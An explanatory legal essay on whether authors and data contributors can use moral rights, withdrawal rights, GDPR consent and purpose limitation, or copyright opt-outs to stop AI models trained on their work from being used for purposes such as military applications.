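The best authority on this is LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a Munich regional court's judgment in GEMA's case against OpenAI. The case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, which OpenAI agreed were in its training data. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a given song were, and received recognisable versions, some with changes. OpenAI replied that users can provoke such outputs, and demonstrated this by giving the chatbot 13 riddles whose answers, strung together, formed lines from two of the songs.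 The judges found that the contrast between these riddles and GEMA's plain questions supported GEMA.

They concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as copying, even though nobody can point to the particular weights that hold a particular song. They compared the weights to a type of JPEG file in which the information about a picture is scattered through the file. On this view, the songwriter's lyrics are still inside the model.

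The same judgment is bad news for most other authors. The court distinguished memorising a text from extracting information about its vocabulary, grammar and meaning, which does not infringe copyright. A model that has only extracted such information from a novel does not contain the novel. As the court noted, researchers suspect that models mainly memorise texts that recur in the training data, so a hit song on many websites is much more likely to be memorised than a novel that appears in the corpus once.

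A novelist could instead object to the copy that the developer made when it assembled the corpus. The European exception for text and data mining may permit that copying, but it does not apply to moral rights. However, the developer was then collecting text for a general model and might not have had a military customer in mind, so the novelist would have to persuade a court to judge the copying by something that happened years later.

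The Munich judgment is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The appeal was still undecided on 31 July 2026, when GEMA largely won a second case in Munich, against the music generator Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that the court forbade Suno to copy certain songs or train on them without consent, but that judgment was not final either.

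### Is anyone using it, and would the public know?

The voters in Thuringia heard Die Höhner's songs. If an army uses a language model trained on a songwriter's lyrics to sort intelligence reports, nobody hears or reads the lyrics, and the army's lawyers would say that the army is using the model and not the songs. The songwriter could reply that the lyrics are in the weights and that the software uses those weights every time it runs.

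If that reply is right, the songwriter may not need the integrity right. Giving the army its own copy of the model would mean copying the lyrics too, and whoever holds the economic right over copying can refuse permission for any reason, including dislike of the customer. This is roughly how the Soviet composers won in Paris. But the songwriter might no longer hold that right. The lyricists in the Munich case had granted GEMA the exclusive right to use their lyrics in AI systems, so GEMA would decide. The developer could also train a version that does not memorise the lyrics and sell it to the army.

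The next difficulty is the link between author and use. Rita Matulionyte, a copyright scholar at Macquarie University in Sydney, has examined it most closely. Her paper *Can AI infringe moral rights of authors* (2023) analyses Australian law, and her Wolters Kluwer blog post *The (forgotten) moral rights in the age of AI* gives an example. In the example, you strongly oppose public surveillance. You take a photo of a friend and post it on Facebook, and Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, collects it and uses it to develop its product. The police then use Clearview's system to monitor illegal protests against Covid rules and arrest several protesters, including your friend.

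Matulionyte thinks it would be hard to show damage to your reputation, because the public doesn't know your photo was used to train the model. A claim based on honour is more promising. In a case about the song "Love Is in the Air", the Federal Court of Australia interpreted honour broadly, so you could argue that the use offends your own sense of honour even if nobody else knows about it. You would probably still lose, because Australian law excuses a reasonable use, and Matulionyte expects a court to find machine learning reasonable. Most countries have no defence this broad, and Matulionyte thinks the question is still open in France and Germany.

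The German wording gives the photographer an argument, since it protects personal interests in the work and does not require damage to reputation. On the personality theory, using someone's photograph for something they detest could injure them even if the use is secret. But a secret use has no audience, and the reasoning in the Höhner case depended on one. The judges stressed that the songs accompanied the chairman's conversations with voters and that the party could profit from the songs' mood. An author could make the link public by going to the newspapers, as Pokémon Go players did, but a court might then say that the author had caused the association.

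LG München I rejected a claim of roughly this type in GEMA's case against OpenAI. ChatGPT had produced altered lyrics, and GEMA argued that naming the real lyricists as their authors violated the lyricists' general right of personality, which in Germany protects people's dignity and identity outside copyright law. In two cases, however, the chatbot had named the band that performed the song, not the lyricist. For the rest, the judges held that the right protects people from being credited with somebody else's creation, whereas these were altered versions of the lyricists' own work. They added that the naming affected only the lyricists' professional lives, where the right protects only against serious consequences such as stigma or social exclusion.

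That claim was about wrong credit, so its failure does not settle whether an author could successfully object to a military use. The court did not rule on whether the altered lyrics violated the integrity right, because it had already forbidden the outputs on copyright grounds. Still, if putting an author's name on a garbled song is not serious enough for a claim to succeed, an anonymous contribution to a model is very unlikely to be. A developer that publicly named a pacifist songwriter as a source for its weapons software would be in a much weaker position.

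### Whose interests would prevail?

An author who gets this far can still lose when the court weighs the two sides' interests. Nordemann (2021), in *Copyright case law of the German Bundesgerichtshof 2015*, describes a 2019 ruling about an artist's installation built into a wing of the Kunsthalle Mannheim, an art museum. The museum demolished the wing and the installation with it. The Bundesgerichtshof called complete destruction the harshest possible impairment of a work, but held that when an artwork is inseparable from a building, the building's owner will usually prevail.

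An AI developer would compare itself to the museum, because it has paid for the model and can't easily remove one lyric from it, whereas the NPD only had to play a different song. The cases differ because the artist in Mannheim wanted the work to survive and the songwriter wants to stop one use of a work, but the burden of obeying a court order would matter in both.

The reasons in the Höhner case apply differently when the defendant is a developer. A songwriter who has campaigned against the arms trade can show public opposition like the band's, but a player who first thought about military robots on reading the news can't. The lack of any real need for the work helps the author before training, when the developer can still use other lyrics. After training, the developer will say that it needs the whole model.

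The Munich court held that training is not a usual use that authors must expect. It was deciding whether authors who put their work online had implicitly agreed to its use in training, so the holding does not settle the weighing of interests. It should still help authors who published before chatbots were widely known. An author who publishes a song in 2026 will find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen its use in training, and perhaps the model's use by military customers too.

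The biggest obstacle may be who is using the model. The judges in 2017 put weight on the NPD's hostility to the constitution. The army of a democratic state acts under a parliament and a constitution, so German judges would probably be reluctant to hold that its lawful work dishonours a songwriter. It would be easier to stop an extremist party from using a model for its campaign, or a deployer from using one to harass people.

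The Munich judgment suggests that German courts would not refuse an order merely because complying would be expensive. The court denied OpenAI's request for six months to phase out the infringing models. When deciding how much security GEMA had to provide while the appeal was pending, the judges said that OpenAI could reasonably be expected to train a new model. Each breach of the order can cost OpenAI up to €250,000. However, the order covers only the copying and output of nine lyrics, and does not limit who may use the models or for what.

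### American law

Most of the large AI developers outside China are American, and the United States has resisted moral rights for as long as other countries have had them. *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights* (Bambauer and Woods, 2024) traces this resistance and predicts that it will defeat attempts to give artists control over AI imitations. The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989, but Congress claimed that existing American law already satisfied Article 6bis, which requires members to protect moral rights. Congress then passed the Visual Artists Rights Act, which covers a narrow range of fine art and excludes works made for hire. American negotiators also made sure that the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property did not oblige members to apply Article 6bis.

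Bambauer and Woods find the same attitude in measures that have nothing to do with AI. In 1988 Congress required distributors to label altered versions of certain classic films, but it repealed the requirement four years later. In 2005 it allowed companies to sell software that skips objectionable scenes in films, which infuriated directors. American courts also treat an employer as the author of what its staff create, so the actual creator has no standing to object. Bambauer and Woods say that in Britain and France creators have moral rights while companies exploit the works, with no discernible effect on how much people create. Both countries do still make films, but Bambauer and Woods don't measure the effect.

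American authors can sometimes get the same result by other means. In 2022 a church in Texas performed the musical *Hamilton* without a licence and inserted Christian themes and anti-gay remarks. The musical's author, Lin-Manuel Miranda, asserted his right to control adaptations, which is an economic right, and made the church apologise and pay damages. Bambauer and Woods advise artists to argue in terms of money and incentives, and to use trademark law, which forbids false suggestions that someone is affiliated with a product. They open with "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song whose anonymous producer used AI to imitate the singers Drake and The Weeknd. Listeners might well have thought the two singers had taken part. Trademark law would not help the photographer in Matulionyte's example, because nobody would think the photographer endorsed Clearview.

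### Recognisable and unrecognisable contributions

The integrity right therefore suits contributors whose work people can recognise when the model is in use, which is clearest with text. If an extremist party ran a chatbot that recited Die Höhner's lyrics to voters, the band could bring almost the same case as in 2014, with a screenshot as evidence. It could sue the party over the context in which the lyrics appeared and, if the Munich judgment is upheld on appeal, the developer for copying them. GEMA's case shows that a collecting society can also assert authors' moral rights in court if they have expressly authorised it.

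A cloned voice raises the same problem for performers. Listeners recognise the speaker and may assume that the speaker agrees with the message, so a campaign advertisement in a cloned voice does the kind of damage that concerned the judges in the Höhner case. In France or Germany, the performer would rely on the separate right for performers, and in the United States, on trademark law or a state's right of publicity, which protects a person's name and likeness.

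Objecting to the imitation of a style is harder, because copyright does not protect style and a court has no particular work whose integrity it could defend. A political party could ask a model for an original campaign song in a band's style without copying its lyrics. If the party let voters believe that the band had written the song, the band might have a claim under the German right of personality, because it would be falsely credited with someone else's work. The Munich judges distinguished this kind of false attribution from the case before them. The band would probably have no claim if the party made clear that the song was an imitation.

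The analogy with the Höhner case does not hold when a model's output reveals nothing about whose work it learned from. This is true for the Pokémon Go players, the photographer whose picture improved a face-recognition system, and nearly every novelist in a large corpus. It is also usually true in surveillance and war, because those deployers want the model's general abilities, not reproductions of particular works. Even if an author's lyrics did appear in a military chatbot's output, a court would most likely prohibit only that output, and the developer could comply by filtering out the lyrics while still supplying the military.

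## The author's right to withdraw a work

An author who wins an integrity case stops one harmful use, but the licence still covers all the others. French and German law also give authors a moral right to end the licence itself. A novelist can use this withdrawal right to take a book back from a publisher in the middle of a valid contract. The right may be less useful than it sounds to contributors who regret what their work helped to build, because an author who withdraws a work has to compensate the publisher, and very few have ever done so.

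### France: pay first, give no reasons

Under *Article L121-4 of the French Intellectual Property Code*, as given by French Business Law, an author who has assigned the right to exploit a work keeps a "right of repentance or withdrawal" against the person or company that acquired it, even after publication. Daverat explains in *Droit de la propriété littéraire et artistique*, a French university course, that withdrawal ends the exploitation for good, while repentance lets the author revise the work before exploitation continues. The author doesn't have to give reasons for either. A pacifist would therefore not need to persuade a judge that a military use had hurt her honour. Most integrity claims against AI developers would probably fail on that point.

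The first condition is that the author must compensate the assignee beforehand for any loss the withdrawal may cause. In June 2000 the Paris court of appeal held that an author who had not offered compensation could not use the right. Daverat thinks this condition explains why authors rarely invoke it.

The second condition is that an author who later decides to publish must first offer the rights to the original assignee, on the original terms. This stops her from using withdrawal to move to a publisher that pays better. The Cour de cassation ruled in 1991 that authors may not use the right to fight pay they consider too low. A court would probably be more sympathetic to an objection to war. But if a novelist withdrew her book from a developer with military customers and then wanted to license it to one without any, she would first have to offer it to the original developer again. The French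 right is therefore a poor way to choose between customers, though it suits an author who wants the work out of circulation altogether.

French law also gives authors alone the moral right to decide whether and how to make a work public. The Cour de cassation held in 2013 that the first use exhausts this right, so once a novel is published, its author has only the more expensive option of withdrawal.

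### Germany: a change of conviction

German law requires a reason. Under section 42 of the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Act on Copyright and Related Rights* (1965), in its 2021 translation, an author may revoke a right of use once the work has ceased to express what the author believes, provided that this makes its continued exploitation too much to ask of the author. The textbook example in Universität Greifswald's *Immaterialgüterrecht* (2026), a set of lecture notes, is a change in political or scientific views. Revocation then goes through several steps:

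1. The author declares the revocation to the holder of the right.
2. The holder has three months to tell the author what costs it has incurred. If it misses the deadline, the revocation takes effect anyway.
3. The author reimburses those costs or provides security for them, such as a bank guarantee. Until then the revocation has no effect.
4. The right of use expires. If the author later wants to exploit the work again, she must offer the old holder a new right on reasonable conditions.

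The compensation must be "adequate" and at least cover the holder's costs up to the declaration, excluding costs of uses already made. Authors can't waive the right in advance. After an author's death, heirs can use it only if they prove that the author was entitled to revoke and either was prevented from doing so or left instructions to do so in a will.

The German condition depends on whether the work still reflects the author's convictions, but most contributors object to how their work is used. Suppose a novelist published an anti-war novel in 2015 and learns in 2026 that an army uses a model trained on it. The novel still reflects her convictions, so she has no ground for revocation. A novelist who wrote an admiring book about war and later became a pacifist would have one, even if only schoolchildren used the model.

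Two less well-known rights in the same Act don't have this problem, and neither requires the author to pay compensation. Under section 34(3), a company can transfer rights of use without the author's consent when it sells all or part of its business, but the author may revoke them if she can't reasonably be expected to let the new owner exercise them. A novelist whose publisher now belongs to an arms manufacturer would have an arguable case. A Pokémon Go player whose scans passed to Niantic Spatial might have one too, if they could show that a scan is a work and that German law governs the licence. Authors can't waive this right in advance either.

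Section 31a covers contracts in which an author grants rights for types of use that are unknown when the contract is signed. The author may revoke the grant until three months after the rights holder sends notice that the new use is about to begin. The author loses this right if the two sides agree on payment for the new use. Training language models may well count as an unknown use under a publishing contract from 2010, but a court would have to decide that. Revoking the grant would stop the publisher from licensing the book for any training, including training the author would welcome.

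### The few decided cases

The Prussian code of 1794 already let authors withdraw from a publishing contract when circumstances changed. Bogedain's history of these rights, *Die Entwicklung von Rücktritts- und Rückrufsrechten* (2019), has more than 500 pages. Its section on the case law since 1965 takes up about four of them and covers revocation for non-use as well as for changed conviction.

Under section 42, the Greifswald notes cite a case about doctoral theses. German universities require graduates to deposit copies of their theses, and one author wanted copies back. The regional court in Hannover allowed the recall, but the appeal court in Celle refused it in December 1999. Bogedain cites the Celle decision for the rule that a revocation does not affect rights in copies already in circulation.

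Daverat's French examples include the 1991 ruling about low pay, the 2000 ruling about missing compensation and a 1988 ruling that people can't use the right to withdraw interviews they gave for a film. All three went against the person trying to withdraw. With so few cases, nobody can say with confidence how a court would calculate compensation in a case as unusual as one about a trained model.

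### Shared and functional works

Both legislatures have cut back moral rights where one author's withdrawal would damage a product that many people made or that others rely on, most clearly in the case of software. In French Business Law's translation, Article L121-7 bars programmers from withdrawing software unless their contract is more generous than the law. Without such a contract, programmers whose code trained a coding model have no right under French law to withdraw that code, whatever their convictions.

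In Germany, section 90 removes the revocation rights for films once filming has begun, and section 93 lets a film's authors object only to gross distortions and requires them to show due regard for one another and the producer. The *Intellectual Property Code*, WIPO's English version of the French law as of 2003, similarly lets a film's authors exercise their moral rights only over the completed film. An author who walks out partway through can't prevent the others from using the part already made.

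Employees also have less freedom to withdraw their work. French public servants who create a work in the course of their duties can withdraw it only if their superiors agree, according to French Business Law's translation of Article L121-7-1. German law applies the ordinary rules to employed authors unless the terms or nature of the job require otherwise.

The provisions about small contributions come closest to the situation of a novelist whose book is in a training corpus. Section 40a of the German Act normally lets an author who sold exclusive rights for a flat fee exploit the work elsewhere after ten years. Subsection 3 lets the parties exclude this if the contribution is "secondary", for instance because it has little influence on the nature of a product or service. A novel that makes up one hundred-millionth of a corpus would surely count as secondary. Under section 31a, when works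 have been combined into a whole and the new use makes sense only if all of them stay in, an author may not revoke permission for that use contrary to good faith. Neither rule limits section 42 directly, but a developer's lawyers would cite them as evidence of how the legislature thinks about joint products.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the novelist, because a screenwriter agrees to join a film and knows that others will depend on the script. French law has a similar category, the collective work, in which contributions merge into a whole that belongs to whoever organised and published it. But the category covers only contributions made for that whole, which fits a labeller's annotations fairly well but not a novel written before the developer existed.

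### Withdrawing from a developer

Most contributors could not use these rights against a model's developer, because they never granted it any rights in their work. The French right applies against an assignee and the German one against the holder of a right of use. A developer that copied a novel from the web is neither, and relies instead on an exception in copyright law or, in the United States, on the argument that training is fair use.

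German law sometimes lets an author whose convictions have changed block a use that statute would otherwise permit. Once a songwriter has let one record company record a song, section 42a requires her to license it to others on reasonable terms. This duty ends if the song no longer reflects her conviction and she has revoked any existing right of use for that reason. Section 46 allows publishers to include short works in collections for religious services, but section 46(5) lets an author forbid this on the same ground. The editor of a hymn book must send the author a registered letter and wait two weeks before starting.

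Section 44b, which permits text and data mining, lets a rightholder forbid mining of works available online by posting a machine-readable reservation. The section has no notice requirement or clause about convictions, and the rightholder can make the reservation for any reason without paying anybody. This is better than section 42 for an author who acts in time, but much worse for one who learns about a military contract after the developer has made its copies, because section 44b has no procedure for taking back a permission that has already been used. The rightholder may also be the publisher, in which case the author has to persuade the publisher to post the reservation.

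Some authors are linked to a developer by contract, usually because their publisher licensed a catalogue to it. The novelist could revoke the publisher's right, but the developer's might survive. In 2009 the Bundesgerichtshof held that a non-exclusive sublicence survives when an author revokes the main licence because the holder isn't using it. A court might decide differently if the author revoked the licence for reasons of conscience, but the precedent would favour the developer.

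That leaves contributors who dealt directly with the developer. According to the Greifswald notes, German law covers them whether or not the licence is exclusive, whereas the French article mentions only assignment. Voice actors are probably the best placed, because section 79 of the German Act extends the revocation right to performers, although section 92 excludes performances in films. An actor who recorded a party's slogans and has since left the party could revoke the company's right to use those recordings, and the company would lose one voice from its catalogue.

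Even with a direct contract, revocation ends the right of use only from that moment, so training that took place under a valid licence remains lawful. The developer's obligations after revocation depend on whether the work is still in the weights. LG München I held that a model which has memorised a text contains a copy of it. On that view, a developer that has lost its licence would infringe whenever it copied the model to a new server or customer. If the model learned only general patterns from the work, the developer only has to keep the work out of its next training corpus.

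### What one novelist would pay

Under the compensation rule, this distinction affects how much a withdrawing author must pay. Suppose, using invented figures, that a novelist licenses a book to a developer for five years for €5,000. The developer spends another €1,000 cleaning and checking the text, and €20 million training a model. After two years, the novelist withdraws the book.

If the indemnity covers only future licensing, she repays the developer for the three years it loses, which is three-fifths of €6,000, or €3,600. If withdrawal also forces the developer to retrain the model at her expense, she owes a further 4,000 times her fee.

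| What the indemnity covers | Sum |
|---|---|
| The three unused years of the licence | €3,600.00 |
| The same, plus the novel's share of one training run by word count | €3,600.20 |
| The same, plus an equal share of one retraining run that 10,000 authors pay for together | €5,600.00 |
| The same, plus a whole retraining run | €20,003,600.00 |

The German text favours the first row. A retraining run comes after the author's declaration, so it falls outside the minimum that she must reimburse. The developer could say that "adequate" compensation should exceed the minimum and include the cost of complying. It might also claim part of the €20 million spent on the original training run, arguing that the run was meant to pay off over the model's whole life. The author would answer that training was a use already made, and that her book accounts for 20 cents of the €20 million anyway.

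French law is riskier for her, because she must compensate in advance for *any* loss the withdrawal may cause. If a court accepted that the developer had to retrain, €20 million would be a loss in the ordinary sense. Her best defence is that the developer does not have to retrain if the model has not memorised the book. The developer would also find it hard to claim a large loss while arguing that one novel makes no difference to the model.

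An author could afford to withdraw a book that has left almost no trace in the model, but she would achieve almost nothing by doing so. If the model can recite her book, withdrawing it would seriously hurt the developer, and she might owe an indemnity that no novelist could pay. There may be cheaper ways than retraining to remove a text, and the indemnity would depend on how well they work.

Waiting for the next training run, or withdrawing together with other authors, would help an author more than legal argument. Developers regularly train new models anyway, so a withdrawal that takes effect at the next run adds only the work of leaving out one file, though the old model stays in use until the developer retires it. If 10,000 authors withdraw together, they can split the cost of one run, and paying €5,600 each is painful but conceivable. Neither country has rules for organising authors in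 this way.

### Deleting the work yourself

Some contributors have tried to withdraw their work themselves instead of taking legal action. In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced a partnership that gave OpenAI access to its content. Several users who had written answers for free tried to delete them or replaced them with protest messages. Moderators restored the text and suspended accounts. One user reported that the site blocked users from deleting certain popular posts, that the protest messages lasted less than an hour, and that the suspension was for seven days.

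The site had the stronger legal position. Users publish their answers under a Creative Commons licence that they can't revoke, and for years Stack Overflow had released copies of all its posts for anyone to download. Deleting an answer in 2024 would therefore have done little to keep it from AI developers, though it would have kept it from other programmers. The withdrawal right wouldn't have changed much. A German user could argue that nobody can sign that right away, but it depends on a change of conviction, and an explanation of how to sort a list seldom expresses a conviction. In France the code in an answer would count as software, which the right generally doesn't cover. Users could also ask the site to erase their personal data, but that is a separate right with its own limits.

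Seth Vargo, a software developer, had more success. In September 2019 Vargo learned that Chef, a company whose software configures servers automatically, had a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Vargo, a former Chef employee, had written Chef Sugar, a small free add-on that many Chef customers used. Vargo deleted it from the public sites that distributed it, and some customers' systems stopped working. Chef restored the code from a copy within hours, as the open-source licence allowed. Chef's chief executive, Barry Crist, at first defended the contract, but a few days later, after heavy public criticism and debate among staff, announced that Chef would not renew its contracts with the immigration and border agencies when they expired.

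Vargo's deletion had no lasting effect on the code, and Chef was free to go on using it. The deletion worked as a protest because customers' systems fetched fresh copies of Chef Sugar from a public site, so removing the code caused an outage that customers noticed and journalists wrote about. A trained model does not fetch its training data when it runs, so deleting a novel or a recording after training does not interrupt the model.

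## Consent given for a stated purpose

Deleting data after training rarely interrupts a model's use, so contributors who care about later uses do better to set conditions before training begins. The most developed rules for doing so are in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A voice recording or a video of someone's living room normally counts, but a novel mostly doesn't, except for what it reveals about its author or other real people.

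### Purpose, consent and objection

A company that collects personal data has to name a purpose, and purpose limitation bars it from later processing the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, the company has to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the original, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the change could affect people and what safeguards exist. If the company relied on people's consent, the usual view is that it needs fresh consent for a new purpose.

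This sounds like what De Hingh wanted. Niantic asked Pokémon Go players for scans to make 3D maps and improve augmented reality, and military drones have little to do with either. But purpose limitation restricts what a company does with the data. Training a model to work out a camera's position is quite close to making 3D maps, so a regulator might accept it as compatible with the stated purpose, assuming the scans still count as personal data after blurring. If Niantic Spatial did the training before it had a defence customer in mind, its deal with Vantor involved only the model's weights.

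That defence gets weaker if the developer already had such customers in view. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which sets out national regulators' common position on AI models, the European Data Protection Board says regulators should expect a developer to explain what type of model it is building, what the model should be able to do and any plans to sell it. The Board thinks some of this context should be clear even at an early stage. It also warns that mentioning AI development in a privacy policy doesn't by itself mean people could reasonably expect it. But it left the compatibility test out of the opinion, so developers still have little guidance on how far a new use can depart from the original purpose.

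People who gave consent may withdraw it at any time, and a company must make withdrawing as easy as consenting. What the company did with the data before the withdrawal remains lawful, but it then has to stop and normally has to erase the data, unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. But most developers never asked for consent. They rely instead on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that lets a company process data it needs for a lawful aim, unless the interests and rights of the people concerned outweigh that aim.

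In such cases, a person can object on grounds relating to their "particular situation", and the company must stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the person's interests. The wording suits somebody hiding from a violent ex-partner better than a pacifist, because millions of people share the pacifist's reason. The EDPB suggests that developers could offer more than the law requires, for example by waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, or by letting people opt out in advance without giving reasons. A developer can cite these measures in its favour when a regulator weighs the two sides' interests, but contributors cannot insist on them.

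Both rights remove one person's data, but neither lets a player leave their scans in the model for delivery robots while keeping them out of a military model.

### Once the model exists

If a trained model still contains personal data, running it is processing under the GDPR, and the company needs a legal ground to do so. Otherwise, the GDPR no longer applies to the model.

The EDPB concluded that model weights can sometimes be personal data, rejecting some developers' argument that they never can be because they are only numbers. A regulator should treat a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract the personal data it trained on, whether through a deliberate attack or accidentally through ordinary questions. The developer has to document this. If a regulator can't confirm the claim from the documents, it may conclude that the developer has failed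 in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

A model built to reproduce a person can't pass the test. The Board's example is a generative model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to mimic their voice. If a voice actor's consent was the legal ground for such a clone, the actor could therefore withdraw that consent and demand that the company stop running the clone. An actor who signed a contract may have no consent to withdraw, because a company can also process data when that is necessary to perform a contract.

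For people whose data merely helped a model to learn something general, the opinion is much less useful. Suppose a developer broke the law by training on personal data without a valid legal ground. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

1. The model still contains personal data and the same company runs it. Regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes running the model unlawful too.
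2. The model still contains personal data and another company runs it. That company should have checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach.
3. The developer has made the model anonymous. The GDPR doesn't apply to running it, so the original breach should not affect later use.

The third outcome is awkward for contributors who object to a model's purpose. A developer can collect data for one purpose, unlawfully train a model on it for another, and still end up with a model that anyone may lawfully run under the GDPR, provided nobody can extract the personal data. Regulators can punish the original breach, and in serious cases may order the company to erase the dataset or even the model. But a regulator concerned with privacy has little reason to object to a model that reveals no personal data, regardless of who buys it.

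The GDPR also doesn't cover national security, which remains the responsibility of each EU country. A Dutch company that trains a model on personal data for the Dutch army would normally have to comply with the GDPR, but the army's own use of the model for national defence would fall outside it.

### The amendments under negotiation

The EU is partway through changing these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would, among other things, write AI training into the GDPR as a legitimate interest. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that member states opposed the new article in a compromise text of April 2026. But their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October, includes a version of the article, now numbered 88bis.

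According to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a summary by the German trade publication KIberblick, companies could develop and run AI models on personal data without consent, on the ground of legitimate interests. They would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. People would have the right to object to any AI processing, whatever its legal ground. In *AI* (2026), the Austrian privacy group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would almost always prevail, even over those of people who were never their customers. It also argues that the promised safeguards add nothing because they already apply.

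That last criticism is mostly right. But the present right to object doesn't cover data that a company processes to perform a contract, so if KIberblick's reading of the text is correct, some voice actors and labellers would gain a right they lack today. For most other contributors, the article would settle a long-running argument about legal grounds in the developers' favour. It wouldn't abolish purpose limitation, but regulators might come to accept "developing AI" as a sufficient purpose, and the principle would then restrict very little.

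A less noticed change, to the rules on coded data, could matter as much. Companies often replace names with codes before they sell data. Under the Council's text, such data would not count as personal data for a buyer who can't identify the people behind it. A developer could then buy coded recordings from a company that had promised its users it would use them only for a narrow purpose, and the GDPR might not bind the developer to that promise.

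None of this is law yet, and as of December 2026 the existing GDPR and the Board's opinion still apply. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in October.

### Limiting what a model may be for

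The GDPR no longer applies to a model once it is anonymous, even if the model is then used in exactly the way its contributors feared. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a lawyer, want the stated purpose to limit the use of the model as well as the data.

They imagine a university hospital that records psychiatric patients who have volunteered for research. The researchers anonymise the recordings, train a model that predicts depression or anxiety from a voice, and sell it to an insurance company, which runs it on people who phone its hotline. The patients have no rights over the sale, because the model contains nothing about them. The callers have rights under the GDPR, but many will agree to the analysis because they need the insurance. heise online's *AI models*, an interview with the two, mentions a real company whose software is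 meant to recognise depressed job applicants by their voice.

Under their proposal, developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected, so the insurer could use its copy only for medical care. Anyone who trains a model on an existing dataset would have to prove the dataset's original purpose and stick to it, even if the data is anonymous. This would stop the hospital from giving the insurer the recordings instead of the model. Developers of models that lend themselves to high-risk reuse would also have to register with a supervisory authority.

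According to Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, the EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap, because it applies when a company puts a model on the market and doesn't treat reuse for another purpose as a risk factor.

Critics of purpose limitation have long complained that it prevents discoveries, since nobody knows in advance what a large dataset will reveal. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that a limit on models would help research, because patients who know that an insurer can't get the model have more reason to take part. That is plausible for hospitals, but it's a prediction about patients' behaviour, not a finding.

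The proposal has more trouble with general-purpose models. Funta and Kohlenz point out in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies rarely collect data to train models and more often reuse data they already have. If the purpose that counts is the one people had when they wrote their forum posts, a chatbot trained on those posts has almost no permitted use. If it is the purpose of the developer who scraped the posts, the developer can state it as "general-purpose AI" and continue as before. The rule works for the hospital because the patients, the researchers and the dataset all had the same purpose, but a web corpus has no such shared purpose.

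The proposal could also block reuses that contributors would welcome. Suppose a suicide-prevention charity wanted the hospital's model for its helpline. The patients might be glad, but the charity's work isn't clinical research, and the hospital can't ask them because it has anonymised their data. The GDPR's compatibility test would allow some judgement here, but whoever applied a similar test to models would be deciding on the patients' behalf.

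Enforcement would also be difficult, because adapting a finished model can take very little data. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes general models trained on brain recordings, some of which hospitals and researchers gathered decades ago for clinical studies. One of these models, BrainWave, needed only five examples to learn to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease. This ability is useful to clinics, but it also means that a company with the weights and a handful of recordings could adapt such a model to a purpose no patient agreed to, and a regulator might never find out. Still, many laws forbid things that are easy to do in private, and an insurer that openly uses a model on thousands of customers is easier to catch than a lone engineer.

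### The copyright opt-out

Many authors see the opt-out in the EU's copyright rules on training as their main protection. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive permits copying for text and data mining unless the rightholder has posted a notice opting out. Section 44b of the German Copyright Act implements this rule. Article 3 of the directive separately permits research organisations, libraries and museums to copy for scientific research, and rightholders can't opt out of this.

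Both articles are about copying. A developer copies a novel when it assembles a corpus, so it needs a licence if a reservation was posted in time. Once the developer has lawfully made its copies and trained the model, running the model involves no further copying of the novel, unless the model has memorised it. Without further copying, the reservation does not stop the developer from later taking an army as a customer.

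It is unclear whether the directive lets an author reserve only some kinds of mining, such as mining for weapons. Even if it does, this would probably achieve little, because a developer isn't mining for weapons when it copies the author's novel to train a general model. The opt-out affects later uses mainly through bargaining, since a rightholder who has refused can offer a licence with conditions. This is realistic for a newspaper group or a collecting society but seldom for a single novelist.

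Because research is treated separately, material gathered for one purpose can also end up serving another. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examines DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion links to web images with their captions. Its curators intended it for academic research and didn't condone training deployed models on it, yet they published it under a licence that allows commercial use. People had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times. LAION-5B is an older collection whose makers advised against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation, and the image generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen were all trained on parts of it. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them removed, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

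### Signals that accompany a web page

kaodro (December 2024) wrote in *Reimagining dataset governance for LLM Training* that there was no standard way to tell developers they could use data for one purpose but not another. Several groups have been working on the problem. The oldest signal is robots.txt, a file introduced in 1994 that tells crawlers which parts of a website to avoid but has no terms for AI training.

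Newer signals let publishers specify which uses they consent to, and *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* compares them. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting one called AI Preferences. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has its own. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the copyright licences of the same name, has proposed CC Signals, with which publishers would ask AI developers for something in return, such as credit or a contribution to the commons.

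| Signal | What a publisher can specify | Can it exclude military use? |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which crawlers may visit which pages | No |
| Content Signals (Cloudflare) | Training, use in outputs | No |
| AI Preferences (IETF draft) | Training, use in outputs, search | No |
| TDMRep | Whatever the publisher writes into a usage policy | In principle |
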